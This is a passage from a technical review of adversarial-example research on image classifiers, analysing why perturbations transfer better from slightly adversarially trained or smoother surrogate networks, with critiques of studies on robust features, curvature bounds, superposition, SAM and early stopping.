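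With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.3 points, which is too small to explain even the smallest margin. Differences between training runs might explain it, because the figures in the last column appear to come from a single network, and that network learned poorly.

Springer and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the margin is a lower bound. The permuted-label network also learned to link robust features to the wrong class, so without any entanglement it should score below 10%. If it followed the visible object, and so answered wrongly, on 30% of the images and guessed on the rest, it would score 7%, and the true margin would be 4 to 7 points. The network's accuracy on permuted labels would show how often it followed the visible object, but the table does not include this figure.

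A more basic difficulty is that "robust" may refer to different perturbation sizes in the two halves of the experiment. A feature that withstands perturbations of norm 1/16 may well break at the larger size used to make a relabelled training set. Such a feature would count as non-robust in training and robust at test time, and the network would beat chance on the images of radius 1/16 without any entanglement between two features. The results for images of radius 1/2 and 1 are safer evidence, but those inverted images may still contain some non-robust features, because adversarial training doesn't remove all of them. The radius 0.5 network of Ilyas and colleagues, for instance, fell from 90.83% accuracy on clean images to 70.90% under attacks at its own training radius. The remaining non-robust features could put accuracy a few points above chance.

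The margins look more convincing on ImageNet-9, but the chance baseline is doubtful. The permuted-label network scored 21.8% to 24.4% on images inverted through robust networks, about twice the 11.1% that Springer and colleagues give as chance. The dataset takes its nine classes from Ilyas and colleagues, who grouped 203 ImageNet classes and put 118 of them in "dog". If the test set kept these proportions, a network that favoured one class could score far above or below 11% without recognising anything.

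One of the ImageNet-9 results suggests that the uneven class grouping affected the scores. A robust network should be little affected by the changes in images inverted through a standard network and should respond mostly to the starting image. On CIFAR-10 it scored 9.93% on these images, as expected if the starting image's class matches the label one time in ten. On ImageNet-9 it scored 44.1%. Equal classes would produce a match 11% of the time, but the uneven grouping would produce one about 37% of the time. This evidence is indirect, and the smaller network may have been less robust, but the ImageNet-9 margins can't be relied on much until someone repeats the test with balanced classes.

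The experiment gives modest support to the claim that some brittle features overlap with the patterns that robust features detect, but it does not show that most do. Springer and colleagues conclude that "at least some" do, which their evidence just about supports.

The CIFAR-10 results for the standard and robust networks may matter more for transfer. A standard network correctly classified 79.9% of the images inverted through a network of radius 1/16, but only 58.3% of those inverted through another standard network. Its accuracy was highest on images inverted through a network of radius 1/32, close to the radius of 1/16 at which transfer peaked in the same study. Standard networks seem to respond better to what a slightly robust network has learned than to what another standard network has. However, the robust network of radius 1/2 correctly classified only 18.2% of the images inverted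 through the network of radius 1/16, so much of what the slightly robust network uses is still too brittle for a more robust network to respond to. If this holds generally, slightly robust surrogates transfer well mainly by exploiting non-robust features that standard networks share, rather than strongly robust ones.

### Other kinds of training

All the networks so far learned from class labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether brittle features are also useful to networks that learn from images without labels. They tried three training methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph and different ones to other photographs. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches of an image, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. The researchers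 then used labels to train a linear layer on each network's representations and measured accuracy on clean images.

Li and colleagues made their training images by matching representations instead of relabelling towards a class. They perturbed a starting image by up to an L2 norm of 0.5 until a standard network represented it like another photograph, then gave it that photograph's label. They made a second set, which contained robust features, using a robust network and no limit on the change. They report accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy that the same method achieves with natural images.

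On CIFAR-10, contrastive training reached 0.433 of its normal accuracy with the brittle images and 0.791 with the robust ones. Across all four kinds of training, including supervised learning, the lowest fractions were 0.307 with brittle images and 0.791 with robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the fractions for supervised training were 0.645 with brittle images and 0.880 with robust ones, and those for diffusion training were 0.141 and 0.861. Brittle features from a contrastive network were just as specialised, giving a new contrastive network 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but a supervised one only 18.71%.

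Li and colleagues conclude that brittle features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training and not "real" features, since a truly useful feature should help under every kind. This conclusion depends on a new definition of usefulness. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as useful if it correlates with the label, whether or not a network learns it.

Methods without labels might also ignore these features for a simpler reason: the perturbations are small. If the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of about 0.25, their total squared variation is roughly $3072 \times 0.25^2 = 192$. A perturbation of norm 0.5 adds at most 0.25 to this, or about 0.1%. A network trained to fill in patches can ignore the perturbation with almost no increase in error, while one trained to predict the label can reduce its error by using it. The cropping and recolouring used in contrastive learning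 may also remove faint patterns. The poor results may therefore reflect the training objectives more than the content of the features. The results were also not all close to chance. In another test, the contrastive network of Li and colleagues classified 78.5% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 0.433 of that is 34%.

A related claim is that robust features are in the data too. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on images with only robust features produced fairly robust networks, with 48.2% accuracy under L2 attacks of size 0.25 and 21.85% at size 0.5. Li and colleagues found 18.93% at size 0.5 with the stronger AutoAttack. Under L-infinity attacks of size 4/255, networks trained on another robust dataset kept only 3.52% accuracy when the training was supervised and 0.23% when it was contrastive. Removing brittle features from the data therefore gives some protection,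 but far less than adversarial training does.

### Transfer between kinds of training

If brittle features are specific to one kind of training, perturbations should transfer poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues found that perturbations did transfer poorly between supervised and contrastive networks, even when both were ResNet-50s, but transferred well between three supervised architectures.

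The design of the attack partly explains this. When Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive loss, classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler attack, which pushed the representation away from its original value, reduced it to 33.20%. Attacking the classification loss reduced a supervised network's accuracy to 0.78%. An attack on one objective may miss weaknesses that an attack on the other would find, so poor transfer does not by itself prove that the features differ.

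In the 2021 sweep, targeted perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 almost never fooled CLIP, which learned from captions instead of class labels, while those from a slightly robust surrogate of radius 1 succeeded about a quarter of the time. The standard surrogate's failure fits the findings of Li and colleagues, whose brittle images also came from a standard network. The slightly robust surrogate's improvement suggests that its perturbations change different features. Attacks on a standard surrogate mainly change the most brittle features, which may be the ones that other kinds of training tend not to pick up. The good results of Li and colleagues with robust images also suggest this.

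CLIP's training is only partly different from training on class labels, however, because captions often name the object in the picture and so provide much of the same information. Contrastive training on images alone does not provide it. The attack on CLIP also used full-size ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16/255, far larger than in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The comparison lacks training images made with a slightly robust network. If masked, contrastive and diffusion models learned more from those images than from ones made with a standard network, at the same perturbation size, then features of intermediate robustness would be shared across several kinds of training, including CLIP's.

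## Mathematical accounts of the rise and fall in transfer

In a linear model, a short calculation can reproduce the whole pattern. Transfer rises when the surrogate is slightly robust and falls when it is more robust, and robust targets resist transferred attacks. In the most developed account for deep networks, the rise comes from smoother loss surfaces instead. The measurements behind that account conflict with the linear model on one point, whether gradient similarity initially rises or falls as the surrogate becomes more robust.

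### A linear illustration

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose four features respond to four perpendicular directions in pixel space, and each network scores an image by a weighted sum of the features. A larger weight makes a feature easier to disturb. If every feature has a usefulness of 0.5, those with weights 1, 2 and 3 stop being robust at perturbation sizes of 0.5, 0.25 and about 0.17.

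The standard target has weights (1, 2, 0, 3) and the standard surrogate (1, 2, 3, 0). Both use the first two features, and each also uses a very brittle feature that the other does not. Adversarial training at a small radius removes the surrogate's weight of 3, and a larger radius removes the weight of 2 as well. An attack moves the image along the surrogate's weight vector, so its effect on a given target is proportional to the cosine between the two networks' weight vectors.

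| Surrogate | Weights | Cosine with standard target (1, 2, 0, 3) | Cosine with robust target (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (1, 2, 3, 0) | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Slightly robust | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Strongly robust | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.27 | 1.00 |

When the surrogate drops its private feature, more of the perturbation budget goes to the features it shares with the standard target, and transfer to that target rises. When the surrogate then drops the brittle feature they share, transfer to the standard target falls. The robust target uses neither feature, so transfer to it rises at both steps.

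The rise in transfer depends on the private features being the most brittle. Swapping the weights, so that the shared brittle feature has weight 3 and the private ones weight 2, gives the standard surrogate a cosine of 0.71 with the standard target. Training then removes the shared feature first, which cuts the cosine to 0.12, and removing the private feature as well raises it only to 0.27. The representation-targeted attacks of Springer and colleagues support the assumption that private features are more brittle, since the features that are easiest to change in a standard ResNet-50 seem to be mostly its own.

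### A lower bound on transfer

A deep network's gradient, unlike a linear model's, changes as the attack moves the image, and a theory of transfer has to allow for that. In *TRS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) derived upper and lower bounds on transfer that depend on how similar two models' gradients are and how quickly those gradients change. They wanted to defend against transfer by training groups of networks that do not share weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues adapted the lower bound to study what makes a good surrogate. They also drew on Demontis and colleagues (2019), who found that perturbations transfer better when the models' gradients align and the surrogate is less complex.

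For an untargeted attack, the corrected proof that Zhang and colleagues give leads to

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge 1 - q - e_F - e_G - \frac{\varepsilon(1+q) - (1-q)\big(c_F - \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S}\big)}{\varepsilon - c_G}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget in L2 norm, $q$ is the probability that the perturbation fails on the surrogate $F$, and $e_F$ and $e_G$ are the error rates of surrogate and target on clean images. $S$ is the lowest gradient similarity between the two models on any image. The other two quantities are distances. The first is

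$$c_F = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y'\neq y} L_F(x+\delta,y') - L_F(x,y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_F\,\varepsilon^2}{\|\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\|_2},$$

where $\sigma_F$ is the highest curvature of the surrogate's loss on any image, measured by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. A perturbation that fools the surrogate must have moved at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient. The distance $c_G$ has the same form for the target, except that it takes the maximum over images and adds the curvature term. A perturbation that moves further than $c_G$ along the target's gradient is sure to fool the target.

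The proof first bounds the probability of transfer from below. Both models must classify the clean image correctly and the perturbed one incorrectly, so this probability is at least one minus the sum of the probabilities of the four possible failures. Two unit vectors with cosine $S$ are $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart, so a perturbation that moves $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient moves at least $c_F - \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ along the target's. A version of Markov's inequality then converts this average progress into a bound on the probability that the target is fooled.

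Smoothness enters through $c_F$. If the surrogate's loss is sharply curved, a perturbation can succeed by reaching a bend in it without moving far along the gradient, and there is no particular reason to expect the target's loss to bend in the same place. A perturbation that succeeds on a smooth surrogate must move along the gradient, which the target may share.

The bound is not informative at realistic values. Take the best case, with an attack that always fools the surrogate, no errors on clean images and $c_G = 0$. It then reduces to

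$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge \frac{c_F}{\varepsilon} - \sqrt{2-2S},$$

and $c_F$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon$, because no perturbation can move further than its own length. The right-hand side is therefore at most $1-\sqrt{2-2S}$, which is positive only if $S$ is above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141 between a standard ResNet-18 and a standard VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and the highest average for any pair of training methods they compared was 0.224. The lowest value on any image, which the bound uses, must be lower still. At 0.141 the formula guarantees a transfer probability of at least −0.31. In their experiments, standard surrogates fooled VGG16 on 90.6% of images at 16/255.

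Most of the slack comes from the second step, which allows for the worst possible perturbation. A perturbation that points along the surrogate's gradient moves $S\varepsilon$ along the target's, which is positive whenever $S$ is. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 16/255 allows an L2 norm of about 3.5, and 14.1% of that is 0.49. A direct attack of size 0.5 reduced the accuracy of Ganz and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 to zero. The comparison is rough because it uses different networks and treats the loss as linear, but it shows how a small cosine can be enough for an attack to transfer when the budget is large.

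Yang and colleagues define smoothness as the fastest rate at which the gradient changes between any two points in the input space. Zhang and colleagues replace this with curvature at natural images, which they can measure. Strictly, the proof requires a limit on curvature between the clean image and the perturbed one, and curvature at the clean image does not provide it. The bound is therefore better read as a guide to which quantities matter than as a guarantee.

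Even as a guide, it does not imply that smoothness always improves transfer. Yang and colleagues used smoothness to reduce transfer, by training smooth networks whose gradients were close to orthogonal. If two models are smooth, the similarity of their gradients at an image, whether high or low, also describes the surrounding region well. Smoothing a surrogate should therefore help only if its gradient already agrees somewhat with the target's.

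### Why adversarial training lowers curvature

Zhang and colleagues split the adversarial training loss at an image into the ordinary loss and the extra loss that the worst perturbation adds. With training radius $r$, gradient $g$ and second-derivative matrix $H$, the extra part is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r}\; L(x+\delta)-L(x) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r}\Big(g\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta\Big).$$

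They assume that the image is a local minimum of the loss, so $g=0$. The worst perturbation then points in the direction of highest curvature and increases the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma r^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Adversarial training therefore penalises curvature, and a tenfold increase in radius makes the penalty a hundred times as large.

The assumption that the gradient is zero is least reliable at small radii, where transfer rises. If the gradient is not zero, the extra loss also includes a term of up to $r\|g\|_2$, which is larger than the curvature term when $r$ is below $2\|g\|_2/\sigma$. Training at a very small radius may therefore mainly shorten the gradient. The conclusion may still hold, because in networks like these a shorter gradient tends to come with lower curvature. Zhang and colleagues use an approximation in which curvature is no greater than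 the squared length of the gradient.

It does complicate the measurement, however. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies its gradient and its curvature by ten but leaves the direction of every attack step unchanged. An attack depends on curvature relative to gradient length, which is how curvature appears in $c_F$. A fall in curvature alone could partly reflect a surrogate loss that has become flatter everywhere, while its gradient turns as quickly as before.

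### Smoothness and similarity at each radius

Zhang and colleagues measured the average curvature and gradient similarity of the surrogates they had tested for transfer. The L2 training radii ranged from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette. On both datasets, curvature dropped steeply at the smallest radii and then levelled off. Gradient similarity to the standard targets declined gradually over the range.

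They explain the rise and fall by how the surrogate's smoothness and its gradient's similarity to the target's change with the radius. As the radius first increases, the surrogate becomes much smoother and loses little similarity, so transfer improves. At large radii, the surrogate is already about as smooth as it can get, but its gradient keeps turning away from the target's, so transfer gets worse. Transfer peaks at the radius where the two effects balance.

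The geometric account also predicts that smoothness matters more in larger attacks, because the curvature term lowers $c_F/\varepsilon$ by $\sigma_F\,\varepsilon/(2\|\nabla_x L_F\|_2)$, which grows with the attack budget. The linear example cannot predict this, because its cosines are the same at every budget. Adversarially trained surrogates lost much of their advantage at small budgets, which favours the geometric account here.

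Correlations across many surrogates show the same shift. With DenseNet121 as the CIFAR-10 target, the correlation between gradient similarity and untargeted success fell from 0.875 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.585 at 16/255, while the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.418 to 0.701. The trend was similar for the other CIFAR-10 targets and less regular on ImageNette. In regressions for each target and budget, gradient similarity and smoothness together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success.

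Those regressions are weaker evidence than they appear because they pool surrogates from many kinds of training, including some with far less similar gradients and far lower success rates than any adversarially trained one. A few such groups can produce a high correlation even if the regression does not explain the peak. A more convincing test would be to fit the regression without the adversarially trained surrogates and check whether it predicts the radius at which their transfer peaks.

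### The distribution-shift conjecture

Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient similarity falls as the training radius grows because the surrogate's training data change. Many adversarial perturbations push an image off the surface, or manifold, on which natural images lie. A larger radius allows more of these images, so the surrogate learns from data that look less like the target's. Networks trained on different data should have less similar gradients than networks trained on the same data.

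They tested the general claim with four common ways of altering training data. Cutout masks part of an image, cutmix pastes in a patch from another image, and mixup blends two images. Cutmix and mixup also adjust the labels to match. Label smoothing moves some of the label's probability from the true class to the others and leaves the images unchanged. The table gives average cosines on CIFAR-10 between ResNet-18 surrogates and VGG16 targets. The adversarially trained surrogate was trained with a radius of only 0.01.

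| Surrogate's training | Cosine with a standard target | Cosine with a target trained by the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 0.140 |
| Cutmix | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 0.160 |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 0.022 |
| Adversarial training | 0.139 | 0.178 |

All four alterations reduced similarity to the standard target, as they should if the conjecture is true. The mixup results fit it especially well, because the surrogate's gradients were far closer to those of another mixup network than to those of a standard one. Label smoothing is harder to explain, because it involves no off-manifold images yet cut the cosine similarity by two thirds. Two label-smoothed networks also had gradients even less similar to each other's than to a standard network's, so sharing a training distribution is evidently not enough to align gradients.

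Adversarial training also leaves the labels unchanged, whereas the alterations with the largest effects all changed them. The experiments therefore support the claim that changing the training data can reduce similarity, but they don't show that off-manifold images are the cause. To test that, researchers could train one surrogate on perturbations confined to the image manifold and another on perturbations of the same size that leave it. Another possible explanation is that robust training removes a network's sensitivity to off-manifold changes, as Srinivas and colleagues argue. Its gradient would then lose whatever off-manifold part it shared with a standard target's gradient, even if the two networks had not learned different images.

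### The missing rise in gradient similarity

The linear example predicts that similarity to a standard target should first rise, from 0.36 to 0.60, but the measured gradients do not show this rise. On CIFAR-10, the cosine was 0.139 at a radius of 0.01, almost the same as the standard surrogate's 0.141, and it declined at larger radii. However, the representation-targeted attacks of Springer and colleagues, which test the same idea of shared features, transferred better from slightly robust surrogates to every target.

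Noise does not seem to explain the conflict, although a standard network's gradient at a single image contains fluctuations that change over very short distances. Robust training removes this noise from the surrogate, which ought to raise the cosine even if the surrogate's features stay the same, so noise in the surrogate makes the conflict worse. Noise in the target reduces every cosine by the same factor. If 15/16 of the squared length of the target's gradient were noise, the example's cosines would shrink from 0.36, 0.60 and 0.27 to 0.09, 0.15 and 0.07. The relative rise would be unchanged and should still show up in an average over many images.

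A better candidate is the difference between the start of an attack and the rest of it. Zhang and colleagues compared gradients at clean images, while Springer and colleagues ran 300 steps and looked at the result. The effect of a finished perturbation on the target $G$ is

$$L_G(x+\delta)-L_G(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla_x L_G(x+s\delta)\cdot\delta\;ds,$$

so it depends on the target's gradient all the way from the clean image to the perturbed one. The cosine at the clean image describes only the first step. Suppose that, with a standard surrogate, the cosine between each attack step and the target's gradient falls evenly from 0.14 to 0.04 during the attack, and that with a slightly robust surrogate it falls from 0.13 to 0.11. The robust surrogate starts lower but averages 0.12 against 0.09, and its perturbations do a third more damage for the same gradient length. These figures are invented, but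 the decay is plausible. Standard training fits networks to natural images and leaves them free to disagree elsewhere, while adversarial training also controls what the surrogate does nearby.

On this reading, the two accounts are more similar than they seem. In a linear model, a private brittle feature can only lower the cosine. In a deep network, it may respond strongly within a short distance and then stop or reverse, which makes the loss more curved. Removing such features would lower curvature and improve agreement later in the attack, even if the cosine at the clean image hardly changed. Measuring cosines at successive attack steps for surrogates of each radius would test this directly.

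The choice of gradient may also affect measured similarity. The loss gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so it can change direction when a network becomes less confident, even if the features stay the same. Label smoothing makes networks less confident, and it lowered similarity a great deal. The lower confidence of robust networks could also explain some of the measured decline in their similarity. Representation-targeted attacks do not use class probabilities, which may be one reason their results differ. Comparing the gradients of individual class scores would remove the effect of the probability weighting.

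The difference in datasets probably contributes less. The clearest rise in representation transfer is on ImageNet, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. However, Springer and colleagues also found a small rise on CIFAR-10, at radii where gradient similarity was not rising. The two studies used different surrogates, so the comparison is not exact.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, treat surrogates and targets as draws from two distributions of models. They bound the attack's expected loss on the targets by its loss on the surrogates plus two penalties, one for how sharply that loss changes around the finished perturbation and one for the discrepancy between the two distributions. The sharpness penalty plays a role like that of curvature in the earlier bound, but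 it applies around the perturbed image, whereas the earlier bound emphasizes the clean one. Zheng and colleagues use the theory to design attacks on sets of surrogates. The theory does not by itself predict how the penalties change with training radius.

### Superposition

None of this explains why independently trained networks share brittle features. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 offer superposition as a possible explanation. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature partly activates others, an effect called interference.

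Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the consequences for a linear network that compresses its input into a few dimensions and then scores each class. If $W_e$ is the compressing matrix and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the vectors that score classes $j$ and $k$, the most effective perturbation from $j$ to $k$ is

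$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j).$$

Each input changes in proportion to how closely its direction aligns with the difference between the two class vectors, even if the input is unrelated to either class.

An example with four classes in two dimensions shows how this affects transfer. Suppose each class has one input, and a network places classes 1, 2, 3 and 4 at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The best perturbation from class 1 to class 2 changes the four inputs in the proportions (−1, 1, 1, −1), so it also raises the evidence for class 3 and lowers it for class 4. A second network that swaps the positions of classes 3 and 4 has (−1, 1, −1, 1) as its best perturbation. The cosine between the two perturbations is zero, and the first has no effect on the second network. If the second network had only rotated the whole arrangement, the two perturbations would have been identical.

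Transfer therefore depends on whether training leads networks to the same arrangement of classes. Stevinson and colleagues varied this by changing the correlations between inputs in a synthetic task. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

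The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final scores and tested whether overlap between class vectors predicted how an attack would affect the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Networks without this layer also showed the effect when strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made them use fewer dimensions. The arrangements of class vectors were also consistent between training runs. The ResNet-50 surrogates in the ImageNet sweep have 2,048 dimensions for 1,000 classes, so their class vectors need not overlap. However, these networks may use fewer dimensions in practice, and their earlier layers may hold many more features than classes.

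*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that the attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because the formula holds for any linear network of this form, including one whose class vectors are all at right angles. The survey adds that the test with equal numbers of classes and dimensions changes the network's width relative to the number of classes, so it does not compare overlapping and separate features in otherwise identical networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

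Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue more broadly that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. In their view, perturbations look like noise because they alter many features whose only connection to the attacked feature is that they interfere with it. This view has to be reconciled with the permuted-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks trained on perturbations learned to classify clean photographs. A new network would not obviously learn anything about the classes from interference between unrelated features. It might if the arrangement of features reflects the data, as in the synthetic task, where correlations between inputs determine which features interfere.

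So far, superposition explains shared weaknesses better than it explains the effect of training radius. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that an estimate of the number of features per dimension falls under adversarial training and correlates with vulnerability at about 0.99. Stevinson and colleagues leave how adversarial training changes the arrangement of features to future work. Superposition could produce the peak only if training at a small radius removed mainly the interference that differs between networks, and training at a larger radius removed mainly the interference they share. This restates the linear example's assumption about private and shared features. Researchers could check it by training several surrogates at each radius and measuring whether, as the radius grows, their patterns of interference become first more like those of standard networks and then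 less.

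## Smoother surrogates made without adversarial training

Adversarial training changes both a surrogate's smoothness and its features, so varying the training radius cannot show which change improves transfer. Other training methods smooth a network without using perturbed images. If the resulting surrogates transfer as well as slightly robust ones, the gain does not depend on adversarial training, and anyone who attributes the gain to features has to show that the other methods change the features too.

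### Smoothing through the image and through the weights

Zhang and colleagues tested two methods that limit how strongly a network responds to changes in the image. Input-gradient regularisation penalises the length of the loss gradient, while Jacobian regularisation penalises the gradients of all the class scores together. If $f(x)$ is the vector of class scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, the two training losses are

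$$L(x,y)+\lambda\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_2 \quad\text{and}\quad L(x,y)+\lambda\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_F .$$

They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which looks for weights $\theta$ at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change $\nu$ to the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\nu\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+\nu).$$

At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The network ends up in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. A simpler method, explicit gradient regularisation, penalises the gradient with respect to the weights. Smoothness instead concerns changes to the image. Both weight-based methods also made networks smoother, but by less than the input-based ones, especially on CIFAR-10.

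Input-gradient regularisation is closely related to adversarial training. To first order, the worst perturbation of size $r$ raises the loss by $r\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, so adversarial training at a small radius $r$ minimises roughly the first loss above, with $\lambda = r$. Jacobian regularisation is also related, because the gradient of a linear feature $w \cdot x$ has length $\|w\|_2$, and for a given usefulness, a larger $\|w\|_2$ makes the feature more brittle. So good transfer from either method would not show that features are unimportant.

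SAM is a more independent test. To shift a first-layer feature $w \cdot x$ by $a$, an attacker must change the image $x$ by at least $a/\|w\|_2$, while the smallest change to the weights $w$ that produces the same shift has size $a/\|x\|_2$. The size of this weight change does not depend on how brittle the feature is. So, at least in a single layer, SAM does not directly target brittle features the way adversarial training does.

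### The comparison on CIFAR-10

The table gives results for ResNet-18 surrogates attacked with plain projected gradient descent. The last column shows the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and a standard VGG16's. The adversarial training value in that column comes from a network with a training radius of 0.01.

| Surrogate's training | Untargeted success on DenseNet121, 4/255 | Targeted success on ResNet-50, 16/255 | Gradient similarity to VGG16 |
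|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.7% | 55.7% | 0.141 |
| Adversarial training | 65.3% | 77.4% | 0.139 |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 63.7% | 89.9% | 0.139 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 84.1% | 87.3% | 0.185 |
| Explicit gradient regularisation | 62.8% | 77.2% | 0.153 |
| SAM | 88.5% | 92.3% | 0.196 |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 91.5% | 98.3% | 0.219 |

SAM improved targeted success on ResNet-50 far more than adversarial training did, and adding Jacobian regularisation brought it close to 100%. SAM alone and the combination also improved success against DenseNet121 at the small budget, where adversarial training reduced it. A surrogate therefore does not need adversarial training to transfer well to standard CIFAR-10 targets.

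However, the results don't show that smoothness alone explains how well these surrogates transfer. On CIFAR-10, SAM surrogates were less smooth than those trained with either input-based method, yet they transferred better than those trained with input-gradient regularisation in 23 of 24 comparisons, and better than those trained with Jacobian regularisation in 18. Their gradients were also more similar to the target's. Zhang and colleagues compared gradients across every kind of surrogate they trained, and only SAM's aligned better than a standard network's with all the others. They connect this to earlier work that treats SAM as approximate Bayesian learning, which averages over many networks that fit the data. Averaging would weaken features that appear in only one training run.

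Input-gradient regularisation comes closer to testing smoothness at fixed similarity. It left the cosine similarity almost unchanged but raised the targeted success rate on VGG16 at 16/255 from 53.5% to 86.7%. However, the cosine measures similarity only at the start of an attack, and the features could have changed without affecting it.

Data augmentation mostly lowered transfer. Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother on both datasets, but even at its weakest setting it cut targeted success on ResNet-50 from 55.7% to 15.4%. Smoothness does not help if the surrogate's gradient points in too different a direction from the target's. Mixup lowered targeted success to 28.0% at its weakest setting, which blended images with a probability of only 0.1. Cutout reduced it the least (to 52.8%) and occasionally improved transfer slightly.

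On ImageNette, the ranking of the methods changed, and SAM did worse than Jacobian regularisation in all 24 comparisons. SAM's targeted success on MobileNetV2 at 16/255 was 52.4%, compared with 88.3% for adversarial training and 86.9% for input-gradient regularisation. These surrogates started from standard networks already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuning with SAM may not move a network out of its starting region of weights.

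### The dispute over early stopping

Stopping a surrogate's training early also improves transfer, even though it adds no penalty to the loss. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021) attribute this to a standard network learning mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later. The same year, Chaoning Zhang and other colleagues argued that very non-robust features harm transfer. On this account, early stopping helps because the surrogate has not yet learned them.

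Benz and colleagues tested the order of learning on images whose robust features indicated one class and whose non-robust features, added by a small perturbation, indicated another. Accuracy on the class indicated by the robust features rose to about 80% within a few epochs and then fell sharply. Accuracy on the other class rose slowly and eventually overtook it. However, the two kinds of feature usually agree in ordinary photographs, so training on photographs puts less pressure on a network to discard robust features as it learns non-robust ones.

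Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, reject the explanation that surrogates learn brittle features late in training. They trained surrogates on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues, and used the surrogates from every epoch to attack ten standard targets. If the explanation were right, transfer from the non-robust version should have kept rising while transfer from the robust version fell. Instead, both peaked partway through training and then fell. They also trained a surrogate on ordinary images and attacked targets trained on the robust and non-robust versions, and the same epoch was best against all of them.

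These results are evidence against the simple view that networks learn robust features early and non-robust ones late, but they are weaker evidence against the claim about *very* non-robust features. Brittleness is a matter of degree, so a network could learn the less brittle features of either dataset first and the most brittle last. If the most brittle features are also the most specific to one network, transfer would peak and then fall on both datasets. The non-robust dataset may not have been a clean test either, since Benz and colleagues describe it as containing both kinds of feature. Gubri and colleagues left two cleaner datasets out of their surrogate experiment because training on them was unstable.

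Their own explanation is flatness. On CIFAR-10, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth at epoch 50 and again at epoch 100. Transfer to each of the ten targets was highest between epochs 51 and 55. The sharpness of the loss with respect to the weights dropped abruptly at both cuts, then slowly rose again as transfer declined. In separate runs with a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, transfer peaked after the cut each time, though the peak was smaller when the cut came at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without a peak.

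Moving the cut is an intervention, so it is good evidence that the learning rate produces the peak. But flatness may not be the reason, because a lower learning rate may also let a network learn fine details that larger updates kept erasing. To test flatness more directly, Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates with SAM. The table compares the average success of attacks from ResNet-50 surrogates on ten targets at 4/255.

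| Surrogate's training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, full length | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Standard, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| SAM with a large neighbourhood | 48.8% | 85.5% |

SAM did about as well as slight adversarial training on ImageNet and much better on CIFAR-10. The comparison somewhat favours SAM, because the researchers chose its neighbourhood size, $\rho = 0.3$, to transfer well on CIFAR-10, but took the adversarial training settings from Springer and colleagues. Early stopping gained 14 points on CIFAR-10 and only 2 on ImageNet, while slight adversarial training gained 6 on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet. If both methods worked only by excluding the same very non-robust features, their gains would probably have been more similar.

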